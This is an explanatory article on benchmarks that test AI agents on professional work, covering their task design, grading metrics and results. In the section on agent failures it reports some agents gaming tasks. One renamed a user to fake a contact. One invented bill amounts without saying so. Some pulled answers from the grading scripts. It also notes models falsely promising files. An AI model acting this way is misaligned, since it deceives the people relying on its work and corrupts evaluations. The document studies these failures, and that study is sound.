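# Agents' Last Exam and earlier benchmarks of AI agents on real work: TheAgentCompany, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

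## What a benchmark of real work measures

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and to track how fast the field progresses as new ones come out. For years the tasks were mostly exam questions and short exercises. Since late 2024, several teams have built benchmarks from work that people are paid to do on computers, such as preparing accounts, laying out circuit boards or editing video.

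TheAgentCompany, released in December 2024, simulates a software company. It has 175 tasks, according to *ShellBench* (2026), a later benchmark of everyday requests. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, with tasks built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). A month later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. In June 2026 a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, released Agents' Last Exam (ALE), which covers 55 fields of professional computer work. The headline figures from these benchmarks differ widely even for the same AI, so they cannot all be the share of human work that AI can now do.

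### From brief to grade

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, files, a browser or desktop programs. The software that connects the model to these tools is called the harness. It gives the model the task, carries out the model's actions, such as running a script or clicking a button, and returns the results. This repeats until the model stops or the time runs out. The harness also manages the model's memory by condensing older text, because a job of several hours produces more text than the model can take in at once.

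A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness it runs in. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used harnesses. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who introduced ALE, found that Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20.4% of the tasks when run in Cursor and 13.2% when run in Claude Code.

One sample task on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page (the company helped fund the benchmark) is to compute legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. The agent starts with a brief, the written instructions that a manager or client would give. Its working environment is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that already holds the input files and necessary software. The agent reads the register, applies the rules and saves its answer in a file. This file is the deliverable, the finished work that is graded.

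The grader may be a script, a person or another language model, called an LLM judge. A script is enough for the legal fees because it can check the agent's answer against an authoritative total. That total is part of the reference output, the expert's own finished work, which stays hidden from the agent. An animation or a building design has no such total, so GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on people to compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists both benchmarks under expert assessment and ALE under rules.

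### Why researchers turned to paid work

Exam questions stopped distinguishing good models from better ones. Most models did poorly on MMLU, a test of undergraduate knowledge, when it appeared in 2020, but within a few years Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were close to acing it, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Harder exams followed, among them Humanity's Last Exam, with questions at the frontier of what human experts know. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using agents in companies, objects that such exams score isolated answers and don't show whether a system can carry out a task or whether anyone can rely on it in operation.

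Some benchmarks test how agents act on short computer tasks. OSWorld has agents operate desktop programs, WebArena has them use websites, and SWE-bench has them repair code from public repositories. But Sun and colleagues find that each covers only four or five of ALE's 55 fields, and they say a typical OSWorld or WebArena task takes minutes. Scores on some of these tests were also approaching the maximum. By the time ALE appeared, GPT-5.5 in Codex had reached 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which introduced a rival test of professional services work, describes existing agent tests as often narrow, contrived and simple.

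The complaint about range has support from outside the teams that launch new benchmarks, who have a motive to criticise earlier ones. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped agent benchmarks onto taxonomies of human work and skills, and found systematic mismatches between where developers concentrate and where labour and economic value lie.

Sun and colleagues observe that AI has passed one well-known test after another but has had little effect on core industries, and they attribute the gap largely to evaluation. They argue that developers improve what they can measure, and that finance, law and manufacturing have lacked a shared test like the one computer vision had in ImageNet.

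Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give more specific reasons why benchmark scores outpace economic effects. Designers often calibrate a benchmark against earlier AI instead of people and limit it to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on it. Comparing an agent's work with a professional's deliverable addresses the calibration problem, but it doesn't prevent developers from training to the benchmark, and it makes grading slower and more expensive.

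The claim that the gap is mostly a matter of evaluation is probably too strong. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that a technology's economic effects lag well behind its capabilities, and that a firm's decision to adopt it depends on much more than what it can do. Even if an agent scored perfectly on ALE, firms might not give it the work.

### Four headline numbers

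ALE reports both a pass rate and a mean score. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent gets full credit, and the mean score is the average grade over all tasks, including partial credit. Partial credit raises only the mean score, so the pass rate can never be the higher of the two, and it can be much lower. In the archived results on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, GPT-6 Astra has a pass rate of 34.2% and a mean score of 59.3% for the same work.

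GDPval uses the win-or-tie rate. Professionals compare the AI's deliverable with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or call a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of these comparisons that the AI wins or ties. A rate of 50% means the two sides are equal only if there are no ties. If a third of all comparisons are ties and the AI wins half of the rest, the two sides are equal but the win-or-tie rate is 67%.

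The Remote Labor Index measures the automation rate, which is the share of freelance projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid human's. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the evaluators consider whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

An invented example shows how far the four can diverge. An agent completes ten tasks, and a script grades each deliverable from 0 to 100. Three professionals then compare each one blind with a human's version, and a panel decides whether a reasonable client would accept it in place of the human's.

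| Task | Script's grade | Professionals (of three) who rate the AI's work as good or better | Would a client accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 100 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 90 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 90 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 80 | 2 | No |
| 7 | 70 | 1 | No |
| 8 | 50 | 1 | No |
| 9 | 20 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | No |

A company could truthfully announce any of four results for the same ten tasks. Three tasks have full marks, so the pass rate is 30%. The grades add up to 700 out of a possible 1,000, so the mean score is 70%. The AI wins or ties 15 of the 30 blind comparisons, a win-or-tie rate of 50%. The client would accept two of the ten deliverables, so the automation rate is 20%.

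The rows for individual tasks show where the scores differ. In task 3 every figure in the spreadsheet is correct and the script passes it, but the layout is so poor that two professionals prefer the human's version and the client sends it back. Tasks 4 to 6 each lack one file that the brief asked for. Two of the three professionals overlook this because the rest is better than the human's work, but a client who needs the file cannot. In task 10 the deliverable does not open. The script treats opening the file as a gate, a yes-or-no check that sets the whole grade to zero if it fails, however much good work the file contains.

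The four numbers could fall in a different order for a different set of ten, but the mean score would never be below the pass rate.

### SOC 2018 and O*NET

To claim that a test covers a large part of professional work, its designers need a list of the kinds of professional work. The usual source is the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC 2018), the US federal government's scheme for sorting jobs into occupations. Each occupation has a code and a short definition. Accountants and auditors, for example, have the code 13-2011 and belong to the larger group of business and financial operations.

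O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a US Department of Labor database built on that classification. It adds descriptions of what people in each occupation do, including individual tasks and work activities. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval covers most of the official work activities for its 44 occupations, which come from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues started from SOC 2018 and O*NET, grouped occupations that do similar work in similar software, and left out sectors whose core work is not digital. The Remote Labor Index uses Upwork's categories instead.

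Both systems have gaps. Lund and colleagues note that O*NET describes American workplaces in American terms and has no separate category for data workers, the people whose labour helps build AI systems. They worry more about the premise that a job is a set of separate tasks. A list of tasks leaves out judgment, trust and working relationships, as well as the order in which the tasks depend on one another.

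Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and many tasks do not justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. That choice is reasonable for tracking the strongest models, but it is less useful for learning how much ordinary office work agents can do, because the excluded fields contain a lot of it.

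### Realism, breadth and difficulty

Realism is how closely a task matches work that someone was paid to do. It depends on where the brief came from, whether the files and software are the ones a professional would use, and whether a client or employer would want the deliverable. An invented assignment in a simulated company is less realistic than a project that a freelancer completed and sold, even if both require the same skills.

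A benchmark's breadth is the range of work it covers. Sun and colleagues used a language model to help map earlier benchmarks onto ALE's 55 fields. GDPval covers 16 of them, the Remote Labor Index 14 and ALE all 55. This measure favours ALE, because Sun and colleagues drew up the fields and then collected tasks to fill them. It also doesn't capture how thoroughly a benchmark covers each field. The revised public version of ALE has 122 tasks for its 55 fields, and Snorkel AI's breakdown by industry shows two legal tasks and one in the social sciences. A benchmark can also be broad without being realistic. MMLU, a set of exam questions, covers 26 fields by the same mapping, more than GDPval.

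A task's difficulty is the hours of skilled work, the specialist knowledge and the number of dependent steps it requires. The benchmark with the lowest scores isn't necessarily the hardest, because a strict grader can give low scores on an easy task, as happened with task 3 in the invented example when the client judged it. The time a person needs to do the task depends less on the grading, but it is still a rough measure of difficulty. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours, but 新智元 reports that the usual pattern in programming, where tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, does not hold there.

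### One model on three tests

Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, has results on all three of the newer benchmarks. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on GDPval-AA, the firm's own version of GDPval, with an Elo rating of 1932, which measures its performance relative to other models. In the same month Sun and colleagues reported a pass rate of 22.0% on ALE, and in July the Center for AI Safety published an automation rate of 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic has since upgraded the model, most recently to Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

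The contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in autumn 2025 was starker. Gizmodo reported that the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, had a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had an automation rate of 2.5%. On both benchmarks, people graded the AI's work by comparing it with a professional's.

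## December 2024: TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm

TheAgentCompany, created by a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, came before both of these benchmarks. Unlike them, it relies mostly on programs for grading and does not compare the agent's work with a professional's. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, describe a dispute between people who expected AI to automate most human labour within a couple of years and people who doubted that language models could reason at all. They attribute part of the disagreement to a lack of objective tests of everyday office work, so they built a small simulated company for agents to work in.

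### The company and its staff

The firm is an imaginary start-up that sells databases and AI software. Its products are real open-source projects, including the graph database JanusGraph and the streaming database RisingWave. Much of the data on its internal websites also comes from real software projects. Co-authors with some experience of the relevant jobs put together the rest of the data.

The agent gets a workspace with a browser, a code editor and a Linux terminal, much like an employee's laptop. From there it can reach four internal services: GitLab for code and the technical wiki, ownCloud for shared files and office documents, Plane for projects and their open issues, and RocketChat for messages. All four are open-source programs that a research group can run on its own machines and reset to the same state, so scores don't depend on changes to live websites.

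The agent also has 17 colleagues. In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all of them, using profiles that list each colleague's name, role, responsibilities and projects. For example, Sarah Johnson is the chief technology officer and David Wong is the finance director.

Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 in other areas. In one software task, the agent has to build JanusGraph from source code and run it as a local server. In one finance task, it has to fill in a section of a US tax form from the company's accounts and ask a simulated colleague, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions.

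### How the team chose and wrote the tasks

To find jobs that many people do and that pay well, Xu and colleagues multiplied the number of workers in each O*NET job category by the median salary. General managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers ranked near the top. The researchers then dropped jobs that need extensive physical work, such as nursing, and chose to simulate a software company because it would include several of the remaining jobs.

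The team drew the tasks from O*NET's task lists, their own experience and brainstorming with language models. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours over two months on the instructions, files and grading programs, or about 17 hours per task. Two senior HR and administrative staff helped with the HR, administrative and finance tasks. The team required a screenshot for every task to prove that a correct solution got full marks.

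TheAgentCompany was carefully built, but nobody had ever needed the results of its tasks. The same team wrote the briefs and marking schemes and supplied the missing files. They favoured tasks with clear goals because a program had to check them. Xu and colleagues concede that the tasks are therefore fairly simple and include no creative work, such as designing a system's architecture. They add that tasks written from introspection may differ from what companies actually do.

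When a task needed data that the simulated company didn't have, the team added it, so some files exist only because a task calls for them. The 2026 benchmark *WorkWorlds* instead builds the company before the task. TheAgentCompany's coverage outside software is also thin. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticizes its cursory treatment of finance.

### Asking colleagues for information

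In TheAgentCompany, unlike in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and ALE, some of the information that the agent needs is in neither the brief nor the files, and the agent has to find out whom to ask. To write a job advertisement, it must get the required qualifications and the salary range from a project manager. In another task it collects a team's equipment order, finds that the total of $4,704 is over the department's budget, and negotiates a smaller order with the engineer who made the request. Arranging a meeting between two people takes several rounds of messages because they are free on different days.

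In this respect, the simulated firm is more like a salaried job than a finished freelance project is, because a freelance brief already contains most of what the client wanted to say. The feature's value depends on the quality of the simulated colleagues. Xu et al. examined 41 tasks involving simulated colleagues in an early version and found only one run that went wrong because of them, due to an ambiguous role description.

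Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, found more faults in the benchmark when they ran it at Microsoft. The simulated colleagues missed messages, ended conversations while a reply was still due and carried memories over from earlier tasks. The researchers fixed all three faults and had GPT-5 play the colleagues. These faults, rather than the agents, may have caused some of the failures in older results. The simulated colleagues are also easier to deal with than many real ones. They answer politely and to the point in the sample conversations that Xu and colleagues print.

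### Checkpoints and partial credit

Each task has checkpoints, which are intermediate results worth a set number of points. A checkpoint can cover an action (the agent copied the code repository), the accuracy of data (all 16 answers on the tax form are right) or contact with a colleague (the agent asked the correct finance director). Most graders are short Python programs that inspect the files, the state of the internal websites or the record of the agent's actions. In 51 tasks, an LLM judge supplements these programs, mainly where matching keywords is not enough. ALE also relies mainly on programmed checks, but adds gates.

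The agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Otherwise it gets partial credit:

Task score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the formula with a task in which the agent manages a sprint, a short planning period, for the RisingWave project:

| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
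|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint in Plane | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible in RocketChat | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 2 | 1 |
| Share a summary report on ownCloud | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 1 | 0 |

The agent copied the code but failed to run the measurement and never produced the report. It earned 4 of 8 points, so its score is 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, or 25%. With 7 points it would have scored 44%, and with all 8 it would have scored 100%, so the last point adds more to the score than the first seven together. The formula does give 0.44 for 7 points out of 8, although a note in Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, an adaptation of ten of the tasks for a public library of AI tests, suggests that a leaderboard score of 0.44 for that result must be a mistake.

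Inspect Evals has better grounds for its complaints about the grading programs. Many of the programs it adapted have problems. Some reject correct answers over small formatting differences, and others require results that the task never mentioned, so an agent can do the work correctly and still fail. Full marks are possible, though, because people completed every task while the team was building the benchmark.

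### Results from 2024 to 2026

The first models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness that gave them a terminal, a Python interpreter and a text-based browser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest pass rate, 24.0%. Xu and colleagues later added newer models, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reported 33.1% with OpenHands-Versa, a version of the harness that also gives the model screenshots of web pages. Mak and colleagues published the newest scores in September 2026. Their best agents had only a shell, a command line for running programs.

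| Model | Harness | Pass rate | Mean score | Steps per task | Cost per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 8.6% | 16.7% | 14.6 | $1.30 | Xu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenHands | 11.4% | 19.0% | 39.9 | $0.60 | Xu and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands | 24.0% | 34.4% | 29.2 | $6.30 | Xu and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | 26.3% | 36.4% | 27.8 | $4.10 | Xu and colleagues |
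| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands | 30.3% | 39.3% | 27.2 | $4.20 | Xu and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands-Versa | 33.1% | 43.2% | – | – | Soni and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Shell only | 47.7% | – | – | $0.56 | Mak and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shell only | 50.6% | – | – | $0.37 | Mak and colleagues |

A step is one call to the language model. A low step count can mean that the agent stopped early, as GPT-4o often did on tasks it could not do. Gemini 2.0 Flash spent many of its 40 steps stuck in loops. The costs from 2024 and 2026 are not quite comparable, because Xu and colleagues left out the discount for text that a model has already processed.

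Mak and colleagues report a partial-credit score of 69.4% for Opus 4.8, but they calculate it from checkpoints weighted by effort instead of with the original formula, so it doesn't belong in the same column. The original formula also understates how much agents got done. Doubling Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean score and subtracting its pass rate removes the bonus for complete tasks and gives 48%, the share of available points it earned on the average task.

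The results by type of job surprised the team. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 38% of the software tasks and 39% of the project management tasks, but only 13% of the administrative tasks. No model passed more than one of the twelve finance tasks. Most people would find it easier to fill in a spreadsheet from scanned receipts than to write software. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding because it has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative records private. The groups are small, so a single task can change a pass rate by seven or eight percentage points.

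### How the agents failed

Xu and colleagues single out a lack of social skills. In one task an agent asked its colleague Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, and the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. (The staff list has Chen Xinyi as human resources manager, so the simulated colleague made a mistake as well.)

They also take the low scores on tasks that use RocketChat as a sign of poor communication. That explanation fits the weaker models better than the strong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29% of the RocketChat tasks, almost the same as its overall rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on them than overall.

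The ownCloud web interface was a much clearer obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only 13% of the tasks that needed it. A welcome window covered the page, and agents with a text-based browser repeatedly failed to close it. Soni and colleagues still saw agents getting stuck there in 2025, including one that got caught in a loop while looking for a survey of employees' favourite drinks.

Some agents took shortcuts. One that could not find the right person on RocketChat gave another user that person's name. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Mak and colleagues found agents with shell access taking answers from the public grading programs and reading the simulated colleagues' files instead of talking to them, and blocked both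 routes before the runs they report. If other groups give agents a shell and an internet connection without blocking these routes, their scores may be too high.

Wang and colleagues also supply part of the human comparison that Xu and colleagues could not afford. They hired 48 freelancers for 16 tasks, some from TheAgentCompany and some new ones in areas such as writing and design, and graded people and agents with the same kind of checkpoints. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $2.39 for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents date from 2025, and 16 tasks are too few to give a human pass rate for the whole benchmark.

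### What the rise to 50% means

Part of the increase since 2024 comes from the tools agents use rather than from better models. Mak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 with several sets of tools. With a catalogue of 60 ready-made functions, such as sending a direct message or reading a spreadsheet, it passed 24.1% of the tasks, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. With only a shell, in which it could write its own short programs, it passed 50.6% and used about a quarter as much text. An agent working this way can send commands straight to ownCloud without having to close the welcome window.

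The harness also affected the early results. GPT-4o passed 8.6% of the tasks when run in OpenHands, while GPT-4o and o3-mini together passed 4.0% in OWL RolePlay. OWL RolePlay divides the work among several agents, which often failed to continue from where an earlier attempt had stopped.

The 50.6% is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, have come out since Opus 4.8, but they appear to have no published scores on TheAgentCompany. Frontier labs do not seem to report the benchmark for their new models, and the scores above come from university researchers and a product team at Microsoft. According to OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, the official collection of results was last updated in November 2025.

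Other researchers still use the simulated company. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on it to test agents with very large sets of tools, because the company's four services allow far more actions than other agent benchmarks do.

In newer benchmarks, the simulated colleagues are harder to work with. SWE-CoWork, from November 2026, gives the agent 101 software assignments. In each, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether their code fixed the problem, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

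*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) extends the task to a nine-hour working day with 15 simulated colleagues and a project that the agent cannot finish without them. The agent solves a day only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

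## September 2025: GDPval compares AI work with that of professionals

An agent working on GDPval gets a brief, often with files attached, but has no colleagues to question or company network to search. OpenAI announced the benchmark on 25 September 2025, and Patwardhan and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The title of Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) slightly overstated the results, since the best model still lost just over half of its comparisons with professionals' work.

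### How OpenAI chose the occupations

OpenAI named the benchmark GDPval because it started from gross domestic product when choosing tasks (*Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. From each, they picked the mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn the most.

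GDPval included an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total, with tasks weighted by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. GPT-4o labeled each task that O*NET lists for the occupation as digital or not. Registered nurses qualified, although TheAgentCompany had excluded nursing as too physical. GDPval's nursing tasks cover only the work nurses do at a computer.

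| Sector | Share of US GDP | Occupation with the highest total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | Property and community association managers ($25 billion) |
| Government | 11.3% | Compliance officers ($34 billion) |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | Supervisors of production workers ($51 billion) |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | Software developers ($239 billion) |
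| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | Registered nurses ($323 billion) |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | Financial managers ($148 billion) |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | General and operations managers ($477 billion) |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | Sales representatives, non-technical products ($103 billion) |
| Information | 5.4% | Producers and directors ($17 billion) |

GDPval covers 44 occupations, five from each of eight sectors and four from retail. The nine sectors produce about three quarters of US GDP, and people in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so a GDPval score is not a share of GDP or wages. General and operations managers count as much as concierges, though the managers earn $477 billion in total and the concierges $1.8 billion.

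### The tasks and the people who wrote them

OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write tasks. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation (the average was 14) and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing, the BBC and the US Department of Justice. Each writer based a task on work from their own job and supplied the brief and the human deliverable.

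OpenAI's models screened the submissions for obvious problems, such as tasks that would take only five minutes. At least three people then reviewed each task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it from the information given.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the briefs and input files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and calls these the gold subset. The headline scores come from this subset.

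The median public task takes a professional five hours and is worth $175. Each task's value is its estimated time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. Tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, and from $13 to $4,114. Patwardhan and colleagues count 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities in the public tasks, but only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks (14%). A few tasks are enough to cover a broad activity such as analysing data because it is part of so many jobs.

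### A stage plot for a touring band

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows the full brief for one of the five tasks for audio and video technicians. The technician works for a touring band and must draw a stage plot, a one-page plan that each venue follows to set up the stage before the band arrives.

The brief describes five musicians. Both main singers wear in-ear monitors, small earphones that let them hear themselves. They also each want a wedge, a floor loudspeaker that faces the performer. The drummer sings too but uses only a wedge, which must stand diagonally in front at about ten o'clock. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box.

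The deliverable is a landscape PDF with icons for the amplifiers, microphones, wedges and drums, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The front of the stage must be at the bottom of the page, and the wedges must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right. About two thirds of GDPval's tasks come with at least one reference file, such as a spreadsheet or a drawing, but this brief mentions none.

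A script could check whether the lists are complete, but hardly whether a stagehand would understand the drawing at a glance. The brief also puts the drum kit "center down stage", which means close to the audience, an unusual place for drums. A technician would probably ask the band about it, which the agent can't do.

### Blind comparisons

Graders come from the same occupation as the task. They read the brief and reference files, rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explain their ranking in writing. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

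For the main results, each model did every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard gives both the win rate and the win-or-tie rate, the headline figure in OpenAI's releases.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

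Graders also disagree a lot. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's:

Agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

Graders agree 71% of the time on average. Two graders choosing between the deliverables at random would agree 50% of the time, so the professionals agree much more often than chance but far from always. Agreement is highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Random grading errors also pull every model's score towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones.

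OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agrees with the professionals 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which human graders agree with each other, but it does worst when grading OpenAI's strongest models. Earlier research found that language models tend to favour their own output. The grader also can't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that require internet access or software in languages other than Python. OpenAI therefore still recommends human graders.

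### What a score of 50% means

If two equally skilled accountants do the same task, graders will prefer the second accountant's version about half the time, although both have done the whole job. Similarly, if a model wins half of its comparisons, with no ties, graders preferred its work to one professional's attempt half the time. This does not mean that the model completed half of each task or can replace half of the workforce.

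GPT-5's work was often usable even when graders preferred the human's. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to new graders from the same occupations. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but worse than the human's. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. Catastrophic ratings, about 3% of the total, were for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

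GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the sample is representative, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and 2% were catastrophic. A company would probably care more about those two figures than about whether the win-or-tie rate was above 50%. A model can also win without producing good work if the human deliverable is poor.

### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, ahead of GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's best models had improved roughly linearly over time, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues call these two figures win rates, but the figures probably include ties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put GPT-5's rate of wins and ties together at 38% in a post cited by Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark*.

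Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files and 45% for Excel files, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Language models surprisingly did worst on plain text, but the tasks in that group also come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause.

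The models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their results declined steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade.

The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they didn't follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they never delivered, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

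### More effort, better checks and shorter briefs

GPT-5 and o3 did better with more reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5's formatting errors also looked easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained black squares in place of characters that failed to display.

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general instruction for GPT-5 to avoid unusual characters, convert every page or slide to an image, inspect the image and correct any errors. They also changed the harness so that it could fetch files from the web, and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of runs in which the agent looked at its own deliverable rose from 15% to 97%. The instruction raised the win rate by about five percentage points.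 GPT-5 could already inspect its work but usually didn't, so part of its deficit against professionals came from how OpenAI had set it up.

In another experiment, the researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find a number in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 performed worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the task set, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with the headline scores. But short briefs are normal in many jobs, and professionals fill the gaps with what they know about the client or by asking.

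### Time and cost with a human reviewer

GPT-5 took about one ninetieth of the time that a professional needs for a task, and cost about 1/474 as much. These ratios assume that a company uses whatever the model produces without checking it. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate the saving if a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task when it isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

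The expected time for a task is M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's time, R the reviewer's time, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs to do the task alone. For the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. The same formula gives the expected cost when times are replaced with costs, which are $361 for the professional's work and $86 for the review.

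| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost saving, one try | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A figure below 1 means that using the model wastes time or money. Below a win rate of about 28%, the reviews take more time than the successful attempts save. Even a model that won every comparison would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because a professional would still spend 109 minutes on the review.

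The estimates for repeated tries are less reliable because they use the average win rate for every task and every try. A model may almost always succeed at some tasks and never at others, and a reviewer who kept retrying a task the model can't do would never finish. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would probably adjust the brief after each failure and review faster with practice.

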